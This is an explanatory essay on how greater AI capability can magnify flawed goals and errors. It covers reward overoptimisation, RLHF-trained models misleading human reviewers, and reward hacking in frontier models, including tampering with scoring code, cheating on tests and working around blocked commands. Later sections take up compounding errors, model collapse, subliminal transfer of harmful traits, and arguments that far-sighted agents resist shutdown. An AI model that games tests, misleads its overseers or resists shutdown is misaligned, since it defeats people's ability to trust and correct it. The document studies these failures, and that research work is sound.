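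Four of the nine proxies caused no such fall in the true reward. In Riverraid, Pan and colleagues rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and used the game's own score as the true reward. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and earned more points for passing checkpoints, so both the proxy and the true reward rose. Some of the falls also depend on how Pan and colleagues defined the true reward. In the insulin simulation, larger networks lowered the patient's medical risk but used more insulin, which counted as a worse result because the true reward was low cost. The nine proxies show that greater ability can magnify a flaw, but since the experimenters designed them, they can't show how often this happens in practice.

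### When the overseer's judgement is the proxy

In Gao and colleagues' experiment, a human overseer reading the answers might have noticed the decline. That protection is weaker when the system learns to satisfy the overseer's judgement. The operator wants correct answers but can reward only answers that look correct to the overseer. The overseer's judgement then becomes the proxy, and the system can learn to exploit its blind spots as it learns to exploit flaws in a reward model.

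In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this with 45 reviewers, using tasks for which the researchers knew the correct results. One model with 7 billion parameters answered questions about long passages, and another of the same size wrote programs. The researchers trained the question-answering model on human preferences in two ways, using either ratings of arguments about such passages or general chat ratings. The programming model earned a reward if its code passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that reviewers relied mostly on a few simple tests of their own.

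The reviewers then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which. They had 3 minutes for each question and 10 for each program, and could write and run tests. Training raised their approval by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct answers barely changed. The reviewers also accepted more of the wrong answers:

| Task | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
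|---|---|---|
| Questions, trained on ratings of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, trained on general chat ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The reviewers caught about 70% of the faulty programs before training and about 52% afterwards, even though they spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests. Nobody had asked either model to mislead anyone, but the trained model's faulty programs often passed all the reviewers' tests and were harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer separate functions. On the questions, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often.

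Wen and colleagues also trained models with actual correctness as the reward. Those models got more answers right and misled reviewers far less often when they were wrong, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than training itself. The models were small by current standards, and the time limits were short. The experiment also didn't vary the reviewers' skill, so it doesn't show how the effect changes with the capability gap. Still, it gives the programmer with the tax code direct reason for concern, because the model may have been trained both to pass tests and to write code that looks right to him.

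### Reward hacking in frontier models

A system is *reward hacking* when it scores well in a way its designers did not intend. In current models this often looks like deliberate cheating. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes cases in which models from several developers exploited bugs in the scoring code or tampered with the set-up of a task. When asked, the models disavowed cheating and showed that they knew users did not want it.

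Telling a model not to cheat often did little. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review published by MIRI, reproduces METR's comparison of instructions. The rate of hacking was 80% with the original instructions, 80% with "Please do not cheat" added, and 95% with a request to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended.

The most recent reports disagree about the trend. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had evaluated with the same software. METR also tried to estimate the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270, depending on how METR treated the cheating, and that METR considered none of the values reliable.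 OpenAI's documentation, as R&D World quotes it, acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results".

According to *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's documentation, Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of deliberately impossible coding problems, compared with 45% for its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. When the instructions discouraged hacking, the rates were 20% for Mythos Preview and 37.5% for Opus 4.6. Because these problems have no honest solution, the rates are weak evidence of how the models behave in ordinary work. Rogero cites a Transluce study of real coding sessions, nearly 2% of which contained severe cases of overstating success or weakening checks.

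Comparisons across many models are also mixed. *SpecBench* (2026) compared coding agents' scores on visible and hidden tests. Nearly all of them did well on the visible tests. Even the strongest models scored lower on the hidden tests, but the drop was smaller for stronger models. Rogero reports that two other studies found more hacking in more capable models, with the exception of GPT models in one study and Claude models in the other. *EvilGenie* (2025) found that hacking fell with capability among Anthropic's reasoning models, while OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 hacked at higher rates on ambiguous problems.

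Task difficulty may explain part of the disagreement. Suppose a model solves 60% of tasks honestly and cheats on half of the rest, or 20% of all tasks. If its successor solves 90% honestly and also cheats on half of the rest, it cheats on only 5%. On harder tasks, where the successor solves only 60% honestly, its cheating rate returns to 20%. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found that, for most of the five recent models it tested, hacking rose steadily as tasks became harder. *EvilGenie* also acknowledges that the apparent decline may only mean that cheating has moved to harder tasks.

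Difficulty is only part of the explanation, because models also differ in what they do when they fail. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) recorded no exploits by Claude Opus 4.5, although it failed about 11% of its tasks, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero used exploits in 13.9% of cases. The evidence therefore doesn't show that hacking generally becomes more or less frequent with capability. There is clearer evidence that the most serious hacks have become more elaborate. Early systems stumbled on flaws in simple games, whereas Rogero writes that in July 2026 OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face and several other victims, apparently to cheat on tests. Even if hacking became less frequent, total damage could still rise if each remaining case did much more harm.

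### What can stop the decline

*SpecBench* gives some evidence that a more capable machine understands its operator better, a possibility Wiener left out. Stronger models were better at working out the design behind a set of tests, and relied less on brittle code written to satisfy each test separately. If a vague goal is the only problem, greater capability can therefore reduce it. But the models METR described in 2025 already knew what users wanted and cheated anyway, so better understanding helps only if training also leads the system to act on it.

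An operator can also limit the optimisation. Gao and colleagues' curves have a peak, and an operator who stops there keeps most of the benefit. In their experiment, a penalty for moving away from the original model worked like stopping early, but gave no better true score at a given distance from that model. The peak is hard to find because the proxy score keeps rising past it. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained small models on tasks where the experimenters could measure the true reward, which levelled off in two models and dropped in two others at about the time cheating began. Without such a measure, the operator has to pay for careful checks on a sample of the work, and he can't space them far apart because changes can be sudden, as Pan and colleagues found. They also tried to detect bad agents automatically by comparing their actions with those of a trusted agent, but each detector performed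 poorly in at least one case.

With a better proxy, optimisation can go further before the true score peaks. Gao and colleagues calculated that collecting fresh human judgements and retraining the reward model *k* times during training would add β*d* log *k* to the final true score, assuming α and β stayed the same. Larger reward models also helped in their experiment, but a larger model is not always better when the models come from different developers. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters on pairs of answers, one good and one designed to exploit the scoring. On average they scored the good answer higher in 68% to 84% of pairs, and the 20-billion-parameter model did worse than several smaller ones in most categories. When expressions of doubt had been removed from the bad answer, one model scored the good answer higher only 21% of the time, compared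 with the 50% expected from guessing.

Developers can also close loopholes as they find them. Rogero notes general agreement that harder-to-exploit tests reduce hacking, but reports that when Alibaba's Qwen team blocked one way of looking up answers online, its agents tried other commands to get around the block. The company with the tax software could keep some tests hidden from the model and use them only for a final check. If the company then generates new versions until one passes the hidden tests too, those tests become part of the proxy.

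## How errors build up over long tasks and repeated training

A system with exactly the right goal can still fail a long task if it makes a mistake at one step. If it gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot recover from mistakes, it has only about a 37% chance of completing 100 steps. If it repairs nine in ten of its mistakes, only one step in 1,000 does lasting damage, and the chance rises to 0.999^100, or about 90%. At the same repair rate, the chance falls back to about 37% for a task with 1,000 steps.

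### Whether errors must compound

Yann LeCun has used this arithmetic against language models in general. One of his slides for a March 2023 debate was titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. LeCun assumed that every token has the same small probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which shrinks towards zero as answers get longer.

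This kind of argument assumes that steps fail independently at a constant rate and that the model never corrects itself, as Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They also draw a more optimistic conclusion from the same formula. A model that gets each step right with probability p has an even chance of completing ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps, which is 69 steps at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. Going from 99% to 99.9% would raise the score on a test of single steps by less than one percentage point, but the model could handle tasks ten times as long.

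If the model can correct itself, errors need not compound. Suppose each step has a 1% chance of introducing an error into correct work and a 50% chance of correcting work that is already wrong. The probability that the work is wrong then settles at 0.01/(0.01 + 0.5), or about 2%, however long the task is. LeCun's formula therefore fits mistakes that nobody can undo, such as a payment to a fraudster, but not a wrong line in a draft that the model will reread.

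### Learners that cannot get back on track

Language models first learn by imitating human text, and programs that learn by imitation have trouble recovering from their own mistakes. The roboticists Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analysed this problem in 2010. Suppose a program learns to drive by copying recordings of a good driver. The recordings contain hardly any moments when the car is about to leave the road, so the program has not learned what to do there. If it makes a mistake at one step in 1,000 on familiar road, but gets every step wrong after its first mistake, it will average about 4.9 wrong steps in a task of 100 steps and 18.8 in a task of 200. If it recovered at once from every mistake, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2.

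Ross and Bagnell proved that the total error of a system that learns by imitation can grow with the square of the task's length, so doubling the length can nearly quadruple the error. This happens because a longer task has more chances to go wrong and more steps left to get wrong afterwards. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) also attributes this growth to the learner's inability to get back on track.

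Their remedy, called DAgger, is to let the program drive, record where it ends up, ask the expert what to do in those places, and train it on the answers. *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) gives the resulting guarantee that the error grows only in proportion to the length of the task, provided that the expert could recover from any single mistake with little loss. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* shows that without a condition like that, asking the expert gives no better worst-case guarantee than copying the recordings. DAgger also needs an expert who knows what to do wherever the learner ends up, which the programmer with the tax code does not.

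Later theory suggests that compounding errors are less of a problem for language models than for robots. Language models are usually trained with a penalty that depends on how improbable they considered the expert's choice. According to *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025), a learner trained this way may suffer no harm from longer tasks. That result comes from *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), which also notes that many experiments have observed compounding errors in practice. The result does not apply to robots whose actions, such as steering or gripping, vary continuously. For these, *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites evidence that changing the learning procedure cannot prevent errors from growing exponentially. It recommends changing how people collect the data, or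 having the robot commit to several actions at a time.

### The half-life of an AI agent

METR's estimates of a model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task it completes half the time, can be used to look for compounding errors in real software tasks. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured by the time a person would need. The 50% time horizon is then the agent's half-life, as in radioactive decay. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks. It would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about 52 seconds or less, since ln(0.99)/ln(0.5) is about 1/70.

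A constant failure rate fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve did, with one adjustable number instead of two. Ord took this as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many steps that must all succeed, and that the agents of the time were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. People seemed to do better. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, their success rate at 12 hours would be 0.5^8, or 0.4%, but it was more than 20%.

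In February 2026, Ord abandoned the assumption of a constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis had fitted curves with a second parameter, k, which is 1 if the failure rate is constant and below 1 if it falls as the task goes on. The estimates of k were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. For a system or person with a 50% time horizon of one hour, these values give the following success rates.

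| Length of task | Constant rate (k = 1) | AI agents (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 16 hours | 0.002% | 3% | 14% |

A lower k thus means more success on very long tasks and less on short ones. Ord warned that the data are weak evidence about either end of the curve. The curve he slightly prefers fits about as well as METR's, but its 99% time horizon is only a twentieth as long. An operator who needs 99% reliability therefore cannot tell from these curves how long a task he can safely delegate.

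*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a falling overall failure rate cannot establish that agents become more reliable later in a task. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 90% chance of success for each hour of work, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. The failure rate is constant within every task. The agent completes 50% of the one-hour tasks and (0.9² + 0.1²)/2 = 41% of the two-hour tasks, whereas it would complete only 25% of the two-hour tasks if every task had the same constant failure rate. The overall rate appears to fall only because nearly all the two-hour tasks the agent completes are easy ones.

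Running each task twice can help show whether an agent's reliability changes as it works. In this example, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed is 41%, the same as the chance of completing one two-hour task. If the agent became less reliable as it went on, it would complete the two-hour task less often than it succeeded in both short runs. Zhao made a similar comparison using METR's published data and found no model whose failure rate clearly fell within tasks. For the five strongest models in the older of two data releases, the rate seemed to rise.

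In the newer release, the apparent rise depended on how METR obtained the human times. It appeared for nine of the ten strongest models on all tasks together, but for none of them on the tasks METR timed people doing. The comparison also assumes that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that continues for another hour. The same pattern appears if difficulty for a machine grows faster than the time a person needs. Zhao concludes that only experiments with the same task at several lengths can settle the question.

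### Models that copy their own mistakes

Sinha and colleagues built a simple task of this kind that could be extended to any length. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a whole number from −99 to 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. In each turn it receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best of the seven models in this test, Qwen3-32B, went wrong in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns for half of its runs to go wrong.

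Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number properly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so carrying forward a wrong total doesn't explain the decline. The model might have been affected by the length of the conversation itself or by the mistakes in it. To test these explanations, the researchers replaced the record of earlier turns with an artificial one containing a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

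Even when the record contained no mistakes, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the researchers added more wrong answers to the record. They call this effect *self-conditioning*, and suggest it happens because a model trained to continue a text in the most likely way tends to continue a record full of mistakes with more mistakes. This clearly shows error magnification, although keeping a running total is very different from ordinary work.

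Using a larger model countered only the effect of length. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the record contained no errors, but they too got worse as the share of errors rose. The exceptions were Qwen3 models in *thinking* mode, which have learned through reinforcement learning to reason at length before they answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong, and their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Removing earlier turns from view also reduced the effect of past errors in ordinary models, but telling those models to check their own answers did not eliminate it.

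Thinking also let models do much more in one turn. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If its steps failed independently, GPT-5 made a mistake about once every 10,000 steps.

Sinha and colleagues also report self-conditioning in more realistic tests, such as online shopping, but they caution that their results describe current models and could change with training. Most leading models now reason before answering, so the effect is probably weaker in them. The experiment gives overseers a reason to remove mistakes from the material an agent works from, as well as to correct its results. If the programmer finds that an agent has misread a tax rule, restarting it from clean files may be better than leaving the mistake in view with a correction underneath, though he can do this only for the mistakes he finds.

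### What the latest time horizons add

METR's recent measurements suggest that models fail much less often per hour of work than they used to. METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, but its January 2026 update, Time Horizon 1.1, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the update, explains that METR had added tasks that take people longer and removed some flawed ones. In the new figures, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, has a 50% time horizon of one hour. In May 2026, METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview's was at least 16 hours.

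That figure is at the edge of what METR can measure, since METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Cheating also makes the results less certain, as the very wide range for GPT-5.6 Sol showed. Comparisons with people depend heavily on which people METR timed. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* used a stronger human baseline, which moved the estimated date at which models would match people from early to late 2026. Ord lists further limits that METR acknowledges, namely that its tasks can all be scored by a program, involve no other agents, and provide plentiful resources.

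Automatic scoring matters most for oversight. A model with a 50% time horizon of 16 hours fails half of the tasks of that length. METR knows which tasks the model failed because a program scores the answers, but a company that gives the model work nobody can score doesn't know which tasks it failed.

### Bias and variance in the errors of language models

When nobody can check the work, an overseer may still notice that something is wrong if repeated attempts disagree. Such disagreement can expose variance but not bias. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), which came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, measured how much variance and bias each contribute to the errors of current models.

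They start from the standard formula, error = bias² + variance, and define *incoherence* as the share of the error that comes from variance:

incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

Incoherence ranges from 0, for a model that picks the same wrong answer every time, to 1, for a model whose mistakes scatter so evenly that they leave no bias. Hägele and colleagues measured this variation by asking each fixed model the same question at least 30 times, with different random seeds and sometimes different worked examples in the prompt. In classical statistics, the variation comes from training the same model several times.

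For coding, Hägele and colleagues count each automatic test as passed or failed, so a model that passes a test more often is scored as more incoherent on that test, which the word "incoherence" may not suggest. If a model passes a test in a fraction q of its attempts, its error on that test is 1 − q, its squared bias is (1 − q)² and its variance is q(1 − q). Incoherence is the variance divided by the error, which equals q. A model therefore has an incoherence of 90% on a test it passes 90% of the time, and 10% on a test it passes 10% of the time.

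The models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all from before autumn 2025. They answered multiple-choice questions from GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU (general knowledge), and fixed bugs in real software from SWE-bench. They also answered questions about safety, such as whether they would accept changes to their training objectives. In all these tests, incoherence was higher when models reasoned longer or took more actions. Hägele and colleagues call this their most robust finding.

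Long reasoning usually means a hard question, so they also split the attempts at each question at the median reasoning length. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones but clearly more incoherent. Instructing a model to reason longer, however, improved accuracy. It also slightly reduced incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4, perhaps because models with more room to think go back and correct themselves more often.

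The results for model size are mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their remaining errors became less incoherent on easy questions and more incoherent on the hardest ones, though Hägele and colleagues describe the second trend as noisy. They also trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a procedure that moves step by step to the lowest point of a mathematical surface. In the larger networks, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that the networks learned the correct target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

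A third piece of evidence is an earlier survey in which some people ranked 60 animals, AI models, famous people and institutions by intelligence, and others ranked them by coherence. The entities ranked more intelligent tended to be ranked less coherent. But only 15 people took part, including those who drew up the lists, and their idea of coherence may have little to do with a share of variance.

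Averaging several attempts reduces variance but not bias. Hägele and colleagues tested this with o4-mini on GPQA by averaging the probabilities from E attempts, for E up to 32, and found that variance fell as 1/E while bias stayed the same. If the squared bias is 0.1 and the variance is 0.3, the error is 0.4 and the incoherence, which is the share of error due to variance, is 75%. Averaging ten attempts cuts the variance to 0.03, the error to 0.13 and the incoherence to 23%, but no number of attempts can bring the error below 0.1. Averaging is also of little help with actions in the world, such as sending an email, because an agent usually can't repeat them and average the results.

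Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI systems may fail in ways that look more like industrial accidents than like steady pursuit of a goal nobody gave them. Their example is a system that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They exclude flawed training goals from this conclusion. They divide bias into a model's departure from its training goal and that goal's departure from what people wanted, and they believe their tasks involved no meaningful amount of the second kind. They worry that when a goal is badly specified, this second kind would come to make up most of the remaining error as more capable models make fewer errors of other kinds. They can also measure bias only where a right answer exists, so their results reveal little about hidden or open-ended goals.

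### The dispute over incoherence

The paper drew a lot of criticism when it appeared in early 2026. One critic imagined a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Variance makes up more than 99.9% of this model's error, but the error is so small that the model could be extremely effective. The high share of variance did not reassure the critic that such a model would avoid pursuing goals that conflict with ours. Others objected to the word "incoherence". By the paper's measure, a broken program that always gives the same answer is perfectly coherent, and a good rock-paper-scissors player, who has to vary his moves, may count as incoherent.

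One of the researchers replied that low bias would be good news, because any misbehaviour would then be less consistent over time and between copies of the model. This is true for the tasks the paper covers, where it measures bias relative to what people wanted, but it does not address the worry about goals that show up only in other situations. The researcher agreed that parts of the accompanying blog post were sloppy. The team revised both the paper and the post to use the term "error-incoherence" and to make clear that it describes the make-up of the errors, not how many there are.

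Critics also thought that task difficulty might explain the trend with length. Some considered the result obvious, since models make more slips on harder tasks and nobody expects a wrong goal to become more common there. But on the coding measure, a single test has lower incoherence when a model fails it more often, so harder tasks would not automatically produce the rise with length seen on SWE-bench. A more careful objection is that, even within a single question, a long argument may be able to justify more of the possible answers than a short one can, whichever model produces it. The greater scatter would then come from the questions and would be weak evidence about the models. The experiments do not rule this out.

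Critics said the abstract emphasized results selectively, because larger models were equally or more coherent in most of the experiments. The researcher answered that incoherence clearly rose with intelligence in two of the three settings, but these were the survey and the tiny networks. The evidence supports his later, more modest claim that greater intelligence does not consistently make errors more coherent.

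Critics added that the small models were biased because they lacked ability, not because they pursued other goals, so their errors were a poor guide to superintelligent systems. The researcher expected measured trends to predict such systems better than thought experiments do. Trends in overall error have held over large increases in scale, but the trend at issue here is noisy and comes from models of modest size.

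The programmer can use this distinction whether or not the argument about superintelligence is right. He can have the model write the tax calculation ten times from scratch and run all ten versions on the same customers. If the results differ for any customer, at least one version is wrong, and he can tell this without knowing anything about tax. But if the model misreads the same rule every time, the versions will agree and the comparison won't reveal the mistake.

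Such agreement appears to be common. Zhao cites METR's data, in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs at a task either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. Runs may still fail at the same task in different ways, which a comparison would reveal. Using a different company's model for some of the versions might help less than one would hope. Hägele and colleagues mention evidence that the errors of different models become more alike as the models get larger.

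### Errors fed back through training

Mistakes can outlast the task in which a model makes them, because developers train new models partly on text that older models wrote. In a study published in Nature in 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. The models got worse with each generation. By the ninth, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The researchers call this decline *model collapse*.

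When each generation of a model is trained on the previous one's output, rare kinds of output disappear first. Suppose each generation learns from 100 examples, and a certain kind of sentence makes up 1% of the previous generation's output. The chance that none of the 100 examples contains it is 0.99^100, or 37%. If that happens, a model that only repeats what it has seen will never produce that kind of sentence, and neither will its successors. In terms of bias and variance, a random error in one generation becomes a bias in all the later ones, so pooling several answers from a later model cannot bring the missing sentences back.

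Collapse is much less of a threat if developers keep the original data. When Shumailov and colleagues retained 10% of it in each generation, the models deteriorated only slightly. In "Is Model Collapse Inevitable?" (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared two approaches, replacing the old data in each generation and adding new data to it. For a simple statistical model, they proved that replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations, while adding to it keeps the error within about 1.64 times its first-generation value.

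When each generation's data are added to the earlier data, the error stays bounded because new data make up only half of the total in the second generation, a third in the third, and so on. Their random errors add 1/4, then 1/9, then 1/16 of the original error, so the total approaches π²/6, or about 1.64, times the original. In experiments, language models and image models also collapsed when new data replaced the old, but not when data accumulated. Accumulation is probably the more realistic case, since human-written text remains when machines add to it.

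Accumulation protects less well against an error that is always in the same direction. In the same simple setting, suppose every generation shifts its answers by one unit in the same direction. After 100 generations, the total shift is 100 units if each generation replaces the data. If the data accumulate, it is 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/101, or about 4.2 units, but this sum grows without limit as generations are added. An operator would have to recognise the shift and remove it, which is difficult if each example looks normal.

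Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported in 2025 that a bias can pass between models through data that seems unrelated to it, an effect they call *subliminal learning*. They instructed a model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded anything that was not a plain list, then trained a second copy of the original model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the original model chose the owl 12% of the time, and the trained copy chose it more than 60% of the time.

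Cloud and colleagues found the same effect with a teacher model that had picked up harmful attitudes from training on insecure code. They removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from its lists, but a student trained on the remaining numbers still gave harmful answers to about one in ten harmless questions, while students of ordinary teachers almost never did.

A reviewer who read every line of the training data would have found only numbers. The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student started from different base models. Cloud and colleagues also proved that if the two start from the same parameters, a small enough training step on any of the teacher's output moves the student towards the teacher, or at least not away from it. A developer that trains new versions of a model on the output of earlier versions often meets this condition. Filtering the output would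 not protect the developer, but generating the data with an unrelated model probably would.

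## Short-sightedness in intelligent people and agents

A system can foresee a harmful consequence exactly and still cause it, if its planning horizon is so short that the harm hardly counts in its choices. In reinforcement learning, designers often set the horizon with a *discount factor*, a number γ between 0 and 1. A reward one step ahead counts for γ times its full value, a reward two steps ahead for γ² times, and so on. The agent then tries to maximise the total

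r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Suppose an agent that maintains a company's tax software can save 10 hours of work this week by not keeping a certain record. In fifty weeks the auditors will ask for the record, and rebuilding it will take 1,000 hours. If the agent's weekly discount factor γ is 0.9, it counts the loss as 1,000 × 0.9^50, or about 5 hours, so it skips the record. If γ is 0.99, it counts the loss as about 605 hours and keeps the record. The choice changes when γ is about 0.912.

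Greater ability does not correct short-sightedness. With a weekly discount factor of 0.9, the agent will save an hour today if that loses the company fewer than about 194 hours in fifty weeks, and an agent that searches better finds more chances to make such trades. If it finds 20 like the first, it gains about 97 hours after discounting, while the company loses 19,800 hours. Better forecasting would not help either, because the agent already knew about the auditors when it skipped the record. It would help only an agent that skipped the record because it did not expect an audit.

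### Whether intelligence cures the fault in people

*Delay discounting* is people's tendency to prefer a smaller reward now to a larger one later. *Delay discounting and intelligence* (Shamosh and Gray, 2008) combined earlier studies and found that more intelligent people tend to discount less. *Individual differences in delay discounting* (Shamosh, DeYoung and colleagues) describes the reason as uncertain and tests whether working memory might explain it.

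This is mildly encouraging, but a correlation between intelligence and patience across people does not show that making someone more intelligent would make them more patient. Choosing between a small early reward and a large later one is also easier than most real decisions, where the later harm may be hidden. The correlation may not exist in artificial agents, since a designer can make an agent more capable without changing its discount factor.

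Intelligent people may not notice their own biases well enough to allow for them. *Cognitive sophistication does not attenuate the bias blind spot* (West, Meserve and Stanovich, 2012) found that more able people were no less prone, and if anything more prone, to see biases in others more readily than in themselves. People without this blind spot were also no better at avoiding the classic biases. A *New Yorker* article took this to mean that clever people are more prone to bias in general. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases* objected that, according to West and colleagues, most biases weaken with cognitive ability and the blind spot is an exception.

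A more worrying possibility is that people use their intelligence to defend what they already want to believe. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2013), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, tested this by asking Americans to interpret a small table of results that is easy to misread. *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* gives an example with invented figures:

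| | Cities where crime rose | Cities where crime fell |
|---|---|---|
| With gun control | 223 | 75 |
| Without gun control | 107 | 21 |

In the table, crime rose in 75% of the cities with gun control and in 84% of those without it, which favours gun control. A hasty reader compares only the number of cities where crime rose, 223 with gun control and 107 without, and concludes that gun control increases crime.

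People who were better with numbers more often read a table correctly when it was about a skin cream. When the table was about gun control, their skill helped only if the correct answer suited their politics. As a result, the people best able to read the table were the most divided along political lines.

Other researchers have had trouble repeating this result. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) lists one independent success (in Australia), six failures and three mixed results. The count is open to argument, because one of the listed failures, *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning* (Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, 2019), reported reproducing the effect in a study of 746 Western Europeans. But it did not find greater polarisation among the most numerate. That polarisation was the surprising part of the original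 result, so counting the study as a failure seems fair.

Kahan and his co-authors suggested that the failures came from small, unrepresentative samples. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore tested 2,355 people, about twice as many as in the original study, from a nationally representative American panel that one of the original authors had agreed was suitable. They used the original numbers and five political topics. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics. More numerate people did better, by almost exactly the same amount whether or not the answer suited their politics. On gun control, the partisan gap was 19 points among the less numerate half and about 2 among the more numerate half. This is the opposite of the original pattern, but the difference could be due to chance.

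The larger study is better evidence, so it now seems unlikely that skill with numbers generally makes partisan bias worse. Across the five topics together, that skill did not reduce the bias either. People who calculated better got more answers right, but their politics biased their answers about as much as other people's did. This loosely parallels the agent with the tax records, whose ability and discount factor are separate.

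### Why far-sighted agents may resist correction

A longer horizon would make the agent keep the record, but it would also give the agent more reason to care about its own future. Wiener did not explain why a machine's interests would conflict with its master's, but Steve Omohundro did in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). In a talk about the paper, he gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play once someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. It also has a reason to acquire computers and energy, which would help it play, and its goal gives it no reason to avoid hurting people in the process. Omohundro expected almost any goal to have these side effects unless designers deliberately counteract them.

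The planning horizon determines how strong these reasons are. Suppose the robot wins one game a day, its owner intends to switch it off tonight, and stopping him would take 20 wins' worth of effort. All the later wins together are worth γ/(1 − γ), which is 9 with a daily discount factor of 0.9 and 99 with 0.99, so only the far-sighted robot resists. Short-sightedness is weak protection, however, because a more capable robot might find a way to stop its owner that takes only 5 wins' worth of effort, and then even the short-sighted one would resist.

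In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares call Omohundro's arguments intuitively compelling but mainly philosophical. Turner, Smith and colleagues proved part of the claim in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019). They define an agent's *power* in a situation roughly as how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible goals. Suppose every state the agent could be in has a random reward between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state, much as it would be if switched off, gets an average of 1/2 per step, while an agent that can choose the better of two states gets 2/3.

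Turner and colleagues reach their result about shutdown by counting goals. Suppose an agent can settle permanently in any one of 1,000 states, one of which is being switched off, and cares only about its long-run average reward. If a goal gives each state a different reward, and we shuffle those rewards among the states in every possible way, being switched off has the highest reward in only one of every 1,000 shuffles. The best policy therefore avoids shutdown under nearly all of these goals. In their example of the video game Pac-Man, most ways of assigning rewards to the game's states make it best to stay alive, even though most of them look nothing like the game's real score.

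This result is for a discount factor of 1, where the distant future counts fully. Turner and colleagues conjecture that the best policies for discount factors close to 1 would tend to gather resources at other agents' expense. With a factor of 0, the agent compares only the next rewards, and in their main example it is as likely to take the path with fewer options as the path with more. But a shorter horizon does not always remove the tendency. If one path offers copies of all the other path's options plus some extra ones, then under certain conditions that path is best for most goals at any discount factor between 0 and 1.

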